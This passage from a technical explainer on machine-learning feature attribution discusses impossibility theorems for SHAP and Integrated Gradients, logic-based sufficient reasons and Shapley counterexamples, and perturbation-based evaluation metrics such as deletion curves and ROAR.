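at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0. Since $f(1) = -0.25$ and $f(0) = 0$, every complete method gives the feature a score of −0.25. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $1.5 - 1 = +0.5$. Raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output from −0.25 to about −0.19, and lowering $x$ to 0.9 reduces it to about −0.29. Anyone who took the negative score to mean that a lower value would raise the output would change the feature in the wrong direction.

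The output falls as $x$ goes from 0 to 2/3 and then rises. The score measures the net change from the baseline to the input, while the slope gives the direction of change at the input. With a baseline of 0.5, the score would be about +0.06, and any baseline between 1/3 and 1 gives a positive score. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. At the baseline of 0 the output is exactly zero, but the score still has the misleading sign.

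Very different functions can also get the same score:

| Function | Score at $x = 1$, baseline 0 | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.25x$ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| $-\min(x, 0.25)$ | −0.25 | 0 |
| $0.75x^2 - x$ | −0.25 | +0.5 |

The score of −0.25 correctly describes the difference from the baseline in all three cases, but we can't infer from it whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if the feature increased slightly.

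### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a general theorem. It treats interpreting scores as a hypothesis test. For example, someone checking whether an image classifier relies on a watermark might test the null hypothesis that the model is constant in a feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x_j$ against the alternative that the output varies significantly in this range. For recourse, which means finding out what someone could change to get a better decision, the two hypotheses are that the output increases with the feature and that it decreases.

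The test sees only the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability between 0 and 1. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects a false one. (This has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom.) A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30 per cent of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a better total:

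$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Both quantities are worst cases over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

The argument assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which many neural networks can represent. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range being tested, because the proof changes the model outside that range. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function.

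The functions in the table show how the proof works. Near $x = 1$, $-\min(x, 0.25)$ is constant and $-0.25x$ is not, but both score −0.25. Suppose a test rejects the null hypothesis with probability $q$ given this score. It is then right about the constant function with probability $1 - q$ and about the other with probability $q$, so its worst-case specificity is at most $1 - q$ and its worst-case sensitivity is at most $q$. Their sum therefore can't exceed 1. In general, we can leave a function unchanged near $x$ and change it elsewhere to give it any score we like. This works under both hypotheses, so we can always find two models, one for each hypothesis, with the same score.

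This theorem limits what people can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

#### How often the sign misleads

A worst-case theorem would matter less if misleading models were rare. But even in a simple family of models, the sign of the score can often point in the wrong direction. Let

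$$f(x) = ax^2 + bx,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. We explain the output at $x = 1$ and average over baselines whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is $m$. The score is $(1 - m)a + b$ and the slope is $2a + b$. When $a$ is positive, the two have opposite signs if $b$ lies between $-2a$ and $-(1 - m)a$, and the same happens in mirror image when $a$ is negative. The share of models with a misleading sign is therefore

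$$\frac{3}{8} - \frac{1 - m}{4}.$$

This share is at least a quarter when $m$ is between ½ and 1, but with a single fixed baseline of 0, $m$ is 0 and the share is one-eighth. How often the sign is misleading thus depends on the baseline and on which models we expect to see.

### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the normal way. They repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy on real data, then calculated SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for its input features. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell if the output increased or decreased with a feature, for the recourse task, and if it was flat or varied, for the spurious-feature task. They could compare the results with the networks' actual behaviour near each input.

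The combinations of specificity and sensitivity were close to those of random guessing, for example in the recourse task on wine-quality data and the spurious-feature task on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other, so guessing could do as well.

These results matter more for practice than the theorem does, because nobody designed the networks to mislead. But the results concern behaviour close to the input. Completeness makes scores more useful for larger changes. In a model that adds up separate functions of its features, a feature's score is exactly the amount the output would change if that feature returned to its baseline value. This may help explain why resetting the features with the highest true-to-the-model scores lowered the predicted risk so effectively in Chen and colleagues'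 loan experiment.

### Asking the model directly

Someone who can calculate SHAP scores can also run the model, so they could try the change they are interested in. Bilodeau and colleagues propose evaluating the model repeatedly within the range of interest to find out whether a feature matters near an input. We can change the feature at random, keep the others fixed, and reject the null hypothesis that the feature doesn't matter if any output differs from the original.

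This test never rejects a true null hypothesis, because a constant function gives the same output every time. Its ability to detect variation depends on how abruptly the model can change. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and we want to detect variation of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ evaluations, the guarantee is

$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

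If the fraction $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ is 0.1, then 22 evaluations have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the variation, and 44 have about a 99 per cent chance. Without a limit on the slope, all of a model's variation could fall within a range so narrow that random values would almost certainly miss it.

The scores can mislead even under the same limit on slope, so the comparison is not unfair merely because the impossibility theorem assumes no such limit. Between 0 and 1, the slope of $0.75x^2 - x$ is never steeper than 1 in either direction, yet its score still has the misleading sign.

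The main drawback of direct evaluation is that someone must first say what they want to know. The applicant rejected by the hiring model can ask what the model would output if they had two more years of experience, but the question "Which features were important?" does not specify a change to try. The answer also covers only the changes tested, so changing features one at a time does not show what would happen if several changed together.

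### What stronger assumptions allow

The theorem applies only to complete and linear methods, so it does not cover the gradient, which gives the correct slope for all three functions in the table. It also does not rule out scores that work well on restricted classes of models. If we know that a model is linear, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. We can then divide the score by that difference to get the exact weight, unless the difference is zero.

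A weaker assumption is enough to make the sign reliable. Suppose a bank's model is monotone in debt, meaning that more debt either never raises the output or never lowers it. Then no two terms in the Shapley value for debt have opposite signs. If an applicant has more debt than the baseline and debt gets a positive score, we can conclude that more debt never lowers the output. This assumption excludes $0.75x^2 - x$, which first falls and then rises.

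Satisfying these axioms does not make a score appropriate for every purpose. Haufe and colleagues point out that Shapley values also credit suppressor variables. In some small logical classifiers, Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

### When zero scores justify removing a feature

A feature that the model uses can score zero for one input, so scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores over many inputs and discard the features with the lowest averages.

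Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that even this can fail. They constructed a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. The true-to-the-model score of the first feature is zero at every point on the ring, although the output depends on that feature there. SHAP combines feature values from different cases, so it also evaluates the model at points off the ring. They chose the model's outputs at those points so that the contributions cancel.

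They solve this by calculating scores at those points too. They shuffle each column of the data separately, so each feature keeps its own distribution but loses its relation to the others. They prove that a feature scores zero at every point in this extended set if and only if the model doesn't depend on it there. A small average score over the shuffled data also guarantees that removing the feature has little effect. This holds even for KernelSHAP, a popular way of approximating SHAP scores, no matter how accurate the approximation is.

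This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns what we can infer from the scores at one input about the model near that input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combine scores from the whole range of inputs to answer one specific question about the whole model. Their guarantee holds in only one direction. A feature with a high average may still be removable, for example because it matters only at combinations of values that never occur in real data.

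### Replacing the axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by dropping most of the axioms. They argue that completeness, linearity and the null-player axiom push every method towards similar scores. For a smooth model, the scores equal the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for linear models and, under a further continuity condition, small for nearly linear ones. On images, the product of gradient and difference can behave like an edge detector, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau suspect that other methods that satisfy the axioms may share this fault.

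But this similarity may disappear for strongly curved models. In the one-feature counterexample, the gradient times the difference is +0.5 and the remainder is −0.75, so the two kinds of score have opposite signs.

Their alternative keeps linearity and starts with the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. They choose scores for these models, approximate any continuous model by a weighted sum of boxes, and add up the scores. For two features between 0 and 1, one choice gives

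$$\phi_1(x) = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy,$$

the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second takes every possible value.

This formula has a clear meaning, but it gives odd results if we read it as importance. For the model $f = x_1$, the second feature scores $\int_0^1 y\, dy = 0.5$ at every input, although the model never uses it. Other choices of scores for the boxes lead to other known methods, so someone still has to decide what the scores should mean when choosing them for the boxes.

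### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) extends the negative results to methods that are neither complete nor linear. It represents what the recipient of an explanation already knows as a class of possible models. Seeing the output for one input rules out the models that give a different output, and an explanation of that output may rule out more.

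They then draw a random set of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, it excludes a combination of outputs on this set that was still possible before. It is uninformative if it almost never excludes any, no matter how many inputs they draw. This requirement is weak, because excluding a single combination is enough.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
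|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with limited slope | A function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP, true to the model | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Any of the models in this column or the previous one that the counterfactual results cover |

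The result for gradients holds even though a gradient gives the exact slope at a point. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differs from the straight line $y = x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. Unless we can rule out such ripples, a gradient can be a faithful explanation at one point and still be useless for predicting the output at any other.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explained inputs, because a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy each explanation by changing only in a tiny region. This is consistent with the guarantee from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which requires scores over the entire extended set in the case of exact zeros. Günther and colleagues also count a model as excluded only when the explanation makes it impossible. Someone who thinks sharp changes in tiny regions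 are unlikely could still learn something from a gradient, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work.

The positive results are also modest. The proof for trees of depth $K$ uses a set of more than $2^K$ inputs, so that the tree has no spare leaves. For a depth of 20, that is over a million inputs. The recipient must also know the limit on depth, which the explanation doesn't include. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and accept that uninformative explanations can still help with exploring data or debugging code. Their results cover only tabular data.

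The nearest counterfactual is informative even for very flexible models because it determines the model's decisions across a whole region. If the nearest refused application differs from an approved one by a distance of 3, the model approves every application closer than that. Practical search algorithms rarely guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues obtain a similar result for anchors, which are rules such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments". If every input that satisfies the rule gets the same decision, the rule is informative for trees of any depth. If even a small share of those inputs may get a different decision, the rule is uninformative, because the exceptions could include any case someone wants to know about.

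## Explanations that can be proved: sufficient reasons, soundness and completeness

A rule such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments" is exactly right about a model if the rule has no exceptions, which a computer can sometimes prove. Researchers in formal, or logic-based, explanation start with a definition of this kind and then look for algorithms that meet it, which is the order Haufe and colleagues recommend.

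### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the output at an input $x$ if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the output, whatever the other features are:

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, is a minimal set of features that can change the output if their values change while the others stay the same. For models that output numbers, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

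Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or if they have a high income and no past default. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, with $g$ for the guarantor, $h$ for high income and $n$ for no past default, the rule is

$$f = g \lor (h \land n).$$

An applicant with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor has two sufficient reasons for approval. The guarantor alone ensures approval, and so do the high income and clean record together. Both explanations are correct, so two methods can return different explanations without either being wrong.

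To turn this approval into a refusal, we would have to take away the guarantor and at least one of the other two advantages, so the contrastive explanations are $\{g, h\}$ and $\{g, n\}$. Each must overlap with both sufficient reasons, because otherwise we could change the output without changing the features that guarantee it. For any model, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so algorithms can use one kind to find the other.

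Having several correct reasons for one decision can be a problem in practice. Shanklin and colleagues note that US lenders who refuse a loan must state the "principal reasons". For an applicant with no guarantor, a low income and a past default, the missing guarantor and the low income are together one sufficient reason for refusal, and the missing guarantor and the default are another. A bank could truthfully report only the first pair, and an applicant who then raised their income would be refused again because of the default. The contrastive explanations are more useful here because they show that the applicant needs either a guarantor or both a high income and a clean record.

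### How a solver checks a reason

A solver checks whether a set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason by searching for a counterexample, an input that has the same values for those features but a different output. If the solver proves that none exists, $S$ is sufficient.

To find a sufficient reason, an algorithm can fix every feature and then release them one at a time. After each release, it uses the solver to look for a counterexample. If there is one, the algorithm fixes that feature again. For the applicant with all three advantages, releasing income and the default record first leaves the guarantor as the reason, while releasing the guarantor first leaves income and the default record. The reason the algorithm finds therefore depends on the order, and it may not be the shortest one.

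The guarantee is hard to check because it covers so many inputs. Releasing 30 yes-or-no features gives more than a billion combinations. Some models have a structure that makes the check easy. In a decision tree, we only need to check that every branch ending in a different output conflicts with a fixed value. In a model where increasing a given feature can only raise or only lower the score, we can set the released features to the values least favourable to the original output and run the model once.

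Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk, sorted common models by how hard it is to find one sufficient reason:

| Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic models | Fast algorithms exist |
| Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | Hard in theory, but usually efficient in practice |
| Neural networks | Hard, with some practical progress since 2022 |
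| Bayesian networks | Hard in theory and in practice |

Much of the progress on neural networks comes from proving a weaker guarantee, in which a reason guarantees the output only if each of the other features stays close to its current value. According to the 2025 paper *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, limiting the size of the changes in this way is necessary to get meaningful explanations of these models.

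*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) works under such a limit and also replaces most exact checks with a faster approximation, which calculates bounds that the network's outputs can't cross. If the bounds rule out every other class, the guarantee holds. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive and the method keeps the feature, so a reason may include unnecessary pixels.

FAME also releases many pixels at once, which checking each pixel separately would not justify. In the loan rule, for example, we can safely release either the guarantor or the income for the applicant with all three advantages, but not both. FAME therefore adds up the greatest effect each pixel in a group could have and releases the group only if the total is too small to change the class.

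Boumazouza and colleagues compared an existing exact method, VERIX+, with a combination in which FAME removes pixels first and VERIX+ then completes the explanation. They used images of handwritten digits and traffic signs whose classification could be altered by small changes. Each pixel could change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
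|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 seconds | 224 pixels, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 seconds | 114 pixels, 34 seconds |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 9 seconds |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 138 seconds |

They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. For this they used a standard benchmark model and small colour photographs. All these networks are far smaller than current language models.

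### Accepting some exceptions

A less strict definition requires the output to stay the same with high probability:

$$P\bigl(f(Z) = f(x) \mid Z_S = x_S\bigr) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $Z$ is a random input and $\delta$ is the share of exceptions we will accept. If all eight combinations of the loan features are equally common, three-quarters of applicants with a high income get a loan. With $\delta = 0.25$, a high income alone is therefore enough, and the reason shrinks from two features to one. If we accept too many exceptions, the reason disappears altogether. The bank approves five of the eight combinations, so with $\delta = 0.4$ the empty set qualifies.

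The probability also depends on who applies. Suppose the three features are independent and one applicant in ten has a guarantor. If one in ten has a past default, the bank approves 91 per cent of those with a high income. If half have a past default, it approves only 55 per cent. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, make the same point about an animal recogniser, for which explanations that ignore marsupials may be good enough in North America but not in Australia.

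Anchors, the rules described at the end of the previous section, usually come with a probability rather than a proof. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) found that about 87 per cent of the rules from the Anchors method had exceptions somewhere among all possible inputs. The method allows exceptions, so this isn't a failure by its own standard, but someone who reads such a rule as a guarantee will usually be wrong.

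### Logical counterexamples to Shapley values

A feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature doesn't belong to any contrastive explanation either, because of the overlap between the two kinds of explanation. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed that Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature more importance than a relevant one.

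A function from Létoffé and colleagues with two yes-or-no features shows this. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −½ when $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the only sufficient reason is $x_1$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant.

SHAP uses the average output given the known features. With all inputs equally likely, the average is ¾ when nothing is known, 1 when we know that $x_1 = 1$, and 5/4 when we know only that $x_2 = 1$. The scores are

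$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\right) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Learning $x_1$ raises the average in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The changes cancel, so $x_1$ scores zero even though it guarantees the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva found their first examples by searching through small logical functions, which left open whether larger functions had the same problem. Their second 2023 paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proves that functions with misleading Shapley values exist for any number of features above a small minimum. One of these functions outputs 1 only if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of the other three features are 1. At $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ the output is 0, and the values of the first three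 features guarantee this whatever $x_4$ is. Yet the Shapley value is about 0.17 for $x_4$ and −0.12 for each of the others, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in magnitude. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, a 2024 paper, extends the counterexamples to continuous functions with limited slopes, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

#### Do the scores answer a different question?

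*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, a 2023 follow-up, rejects the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance are simply different measures. It argues that a feature with no role in any explanation can get the largest score while an essential one gets zero, which contradicts what advocates of Shapley values had claimed about them.

The loan rule suggests that both sides are partly right. Take an applicant with a guarantor, a high income and a past default. The guarantor is the only sufficient reason for approval. With all combinations equally likely, the Shapley values are 5/12 for the guarantor, 1/24 for income and −1/12 for the default record. The negative score is misleading as an explanation of what secured this approval, because the default made no difference once there was a guarantor. But it correctly reflects that a default lowers the approval rate on average, which a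 regulator may want to know. A feature that is irrelevant to the output for one input can also matter for another. In the two-feature function, a developer could not delete $x_2$, because it changes the output whenever $x_1 = 0$.

The counterexamples therefore show that a score of zero doesn't always mean a feature "played no part in this output", although it is commonly read that way. They don't show how common such misleading functions are among trained models. The calculations for the two-feature function, the four-feature function and the loan rule also treat every input as equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

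#### A different value function

The critics don't blame Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, from 2024, traces the fault to the value function, which the Shapley axioms leave open. The replacement that Létoffé and colleagues favour is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit when adding it completes a guarantee, and its score is zero if and only if it is irrelevant. For the applicant with a past default, the guarantor scores 1 and the other features score 0. For the applicant with all three advantages, the guarantor completes the guarantee in four of the six orders, so it scores ⅔ and the other two features score ⅙ each.

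These scores can never be negative, so they can't show that a default counts against an applicant. They are also at least as hard to calculate as the originals. The tool nuSHAP approximates them by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it looks for counterexamples only in a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This makes the check fast, but it is no longer a proof about the whole model.

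Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with no features in common. The average was 0.84 on iris flowers, 0.37 on census data and 0.00 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" and that scientists should reassess the main findings that rest on SHAP. The iris result is an exception, and disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is right. Reassessment makes most sense for findings that depended on reading SHAP scores as reasons for individual outputs.

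### Soundness, completeness and consistency

Proofs about sufficient reasons cover only one kind of explanation. In *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025) propose two properties, soundness and completeness, that apply to feature importance, counterfactuals and rules. An explanation method is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if it can explain the model's output for any input. This completeness is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attributions. The paper defines at least one measure of each property for each form of explanation, so correctness becomes a matter of degree.

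Under the loan rule, "applicants with a high income get a loan" is unsound, because the bank refuses those with a past default and no guarantor. The counterfactual "without the guarantor, the bank would have refused" is unsound for the applicant with all three advantages. "Applicants with a guarantor get a loan" is sound, but a method that offers only this rule is incomplete because it can't explain the other decisions. For feature importance, soundness can't be checked until someone specifies what behaviour a score describes, as the dispute over Shapley values shows.

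A method could satisfy both properties by listing every feature's value as the reason for every output. Such explanations would be true but useless, so we also need to limit their length.

Dasgupta and colleagues measure related properties as probabilities over the inputs that occur in practice. If $e(x)$ is the explanation for $x$ and $X'$ is a random input, then

$$\text{consistency} = P\bigl(f(X') = f(x) \mid e(X') = e(x)\bigr),$$

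$$\text{sufficiency} = P\bigl(f(X') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } X'\bigr).$$

Suppose a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency asks whether all photographs with the explanation "contains a zebra" get the same label. Sufficiency covers every photograph with a zebra in it, including one whose stated explanation is a baobab tree. (Sufficiency is also the name of a score based on deleting features, which the next section covers.)

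Consistency and sufficiency can differ even in a simple case. Suppose the bank gives "high income" as the reason to every approved applicant with a high income, and never to anyone it refuses. Consistency is then perfect. But if all eight combinations are equally common, sufficiency is only ¾, because the bank refuses one of the four kinds of applicant with a high income.

High consistency is weak evidence of correctness. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. LIME is not perfectly consistent. Despite its perfect consistency, SHAP gives a score of zero to the decisive feature in the two-feature function. A method that gives every input a different explanation is also perfectly consistent, but only because no two inputs share an explanation. Dasgupta and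 colleagues also prove that nobody can verify these measures from samples unless the same explanations recur across inputs.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof over all inputs also covers inputs that never occur. If no real applicant had both a high income and a past default, a high income alone would guarantee approval in practice, but the proof would still require the clean record. Researchers can exclude impossible inputs by adding constraints, called a domain theory, and this can change which explanations are correct. Critics reported that PyXAI, a tool for formal explanations, had returned a wrong contrastive explanation. The French laboratory CRIL replied that the tool does not return that explanation when the domain theory is taken into account.

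Leaving out inputs can also hide real exceptions. If a bank's records contained nobody with a high income, a past default and no guarantor, a search of those records would find that a high income is sufficient for approval, even though the model would refuse an applicant with that combination.

Like any other claim about a model, a proved reason may not hold in the world. For example, a guarantor can be a sufficient reason for the model to approve a loan even if loans with guarantors are no safer.

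The most practical obstacle is the length of the explanations. In the FAME comparison, even the method with the shortest reasons needed an average of 114 of a digit's 784 pixels, and those reasons held only while every other pixel stayed within 0.05 of its original value. Boumazouza and colleagues treat size as the only way to compare formal explanations, because they are already proved faithful. But a person looking at 114 scattered pixels may still not be able to tell what the network recognised.

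## Scoring an explanation by changing the input

Proofs are rarely practical for large neural networks, so researchers mostly test explanations by experiment. They change the features named in an explanation, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If a heatmap marks a dog's face as the reason for the output "dog", covering the face should lower the model's confidence score for "dog".

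*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests a new attribution method by replacing the sentences of a prompt with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracking how fast the probability of the model's original output falls. The paper reports that its method "wins 40/40 faithfulness tests". Whether these wins mean that its explanations are more correct depends on what the tests measure and how a model reacts to a damaged prompt.

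### Three formulas and two curves

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output we want to explain, such as the probability of the class it chose. Infidelity tests an attribution $\phi$. We subtract a random amount $I$ from the input, and the attribution should predict the change in the score:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi \cdot I$ multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and adds up the results. An infidelity of zero means every prediction was exact.

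Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a rationale $R$:

$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}),$$

where $x^R$ keeps only the features in $R$ and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the features in it support the output almost as well as the whole input does. It has a high comprehensiveness score, because the output suffers without them. Unlike a logical proof of sufficiency, this score tries only one alternative, in which the other features are missing.

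Suppose a simple model estimates the probability that a film review is positive. "Superb" and "gripping" add 4 points each, and "dull" subtracts 6 unless "never" comes before it. The probability is 0.5 plus a tenth of the points, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. The review "Superb, gripping, never dull" gets 8 points, so its probability is the maximum, 0.9.

| Rationale | Probability with only this word | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
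|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it can support the output alone. Removing it doesn't change the output, though, because "gripping" is also enough. "Never" scores higher on comprehensiveness because without it the review calls the film dull.

Infidelity depends on which changes we try. If we delete one word at a time, an attribution of 0.2 for "never" and zero for the other words predicts every change exactly. If we delete "superb" and "gripping" together, the probability falls by 0.4, but the same attribution predicts no change.

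Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking of features. A deletion curve removes the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and a good ranking makes the score fall quickly. An insertion curve starts with an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it. For the film review, the average height of the curve is enough to compare two rankings:

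| Ranking | Deletion curve | Average (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, gripping, never, dull | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.82 |
| never, superb, gripping, dull | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 |

The ranking that starts with "never" wins on deletion, and the one that starts with "superb" wins on insertion.

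Both deletion curves rise at the end, when deleting "dull" leaves the review empty. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests attributions for models that process images and text, replaces each value on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, on the assumption that the curve should only fall. That makes curves easier to compare, but here it would hide the rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

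The film-review model is a formula that gives a sensible answer for any set of words, but a neural network trained only on complete photographs has not learned how to handle ones with parts greyed out. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that its output may fall because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because important pixels are missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because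 it had not been trained on such pictures.

#### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues call their fix ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For every image in the training and test sets, ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. An explanation scores better if accuracy drops more. They trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of pixels removed.

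The gradient, Integrated Gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels or a simple edge detector that ignores the model. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. Two other methods did much better than random. Both make 15 noisy copies of the image and calculate an attribution for each. One method then averages the squares of the attributions, and the other takes their variance.

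However, ROAR tests new models rather than the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that it therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. For the earlier model $f = x_1$, where $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, an explanation that names $x_1$ is correct. But if we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. ROAR is closer to the risk-based definition of importance than to the functional one. Under the risk-based definition, a feature is important if the model performs worse when we drop the feature and retrain.

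Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but they argue that if accuracy drops, the original model very likely found the removed features informative. They also remove increasing shares of the features, because a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last of several redundant features has been removed.

The ROAR paper's own artificial example shows that a trained model can use features that a new model would not need. The example has 16 features, all containing noise from a shared source, but only four carry information about the target. Without retraining, removing the 12 uninformative features first made accuracy fall quickly. This result correctly shows that the trained model used those features, since a good model uses them to cancel the shared noise, although the paper treats it as the old test's mistake. After retraining, the other four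 features are enough, so ROAR correctly shows that a new model would not need the 12.

#### Filling the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the holes left by removing pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. A retrained network can infer the answer from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

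In their formula, $C$ is the class, $M$ records which pixels are missing and $x'$ is the altered image:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left-hand side is the information that a retrained network can use, and it determines the ROAR result. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The other two terms almost cancel if the altered image gives few clues about which pixels are missing. But if the missing pixels are obvious, the last term is zero and all the class information in the shape they form affects the result.

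Rong and colleagues measured how much information the shapes carry by training a network on them alone, with no pixel values. The shapes came from explanations of small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network classified almost 80 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full pictures.

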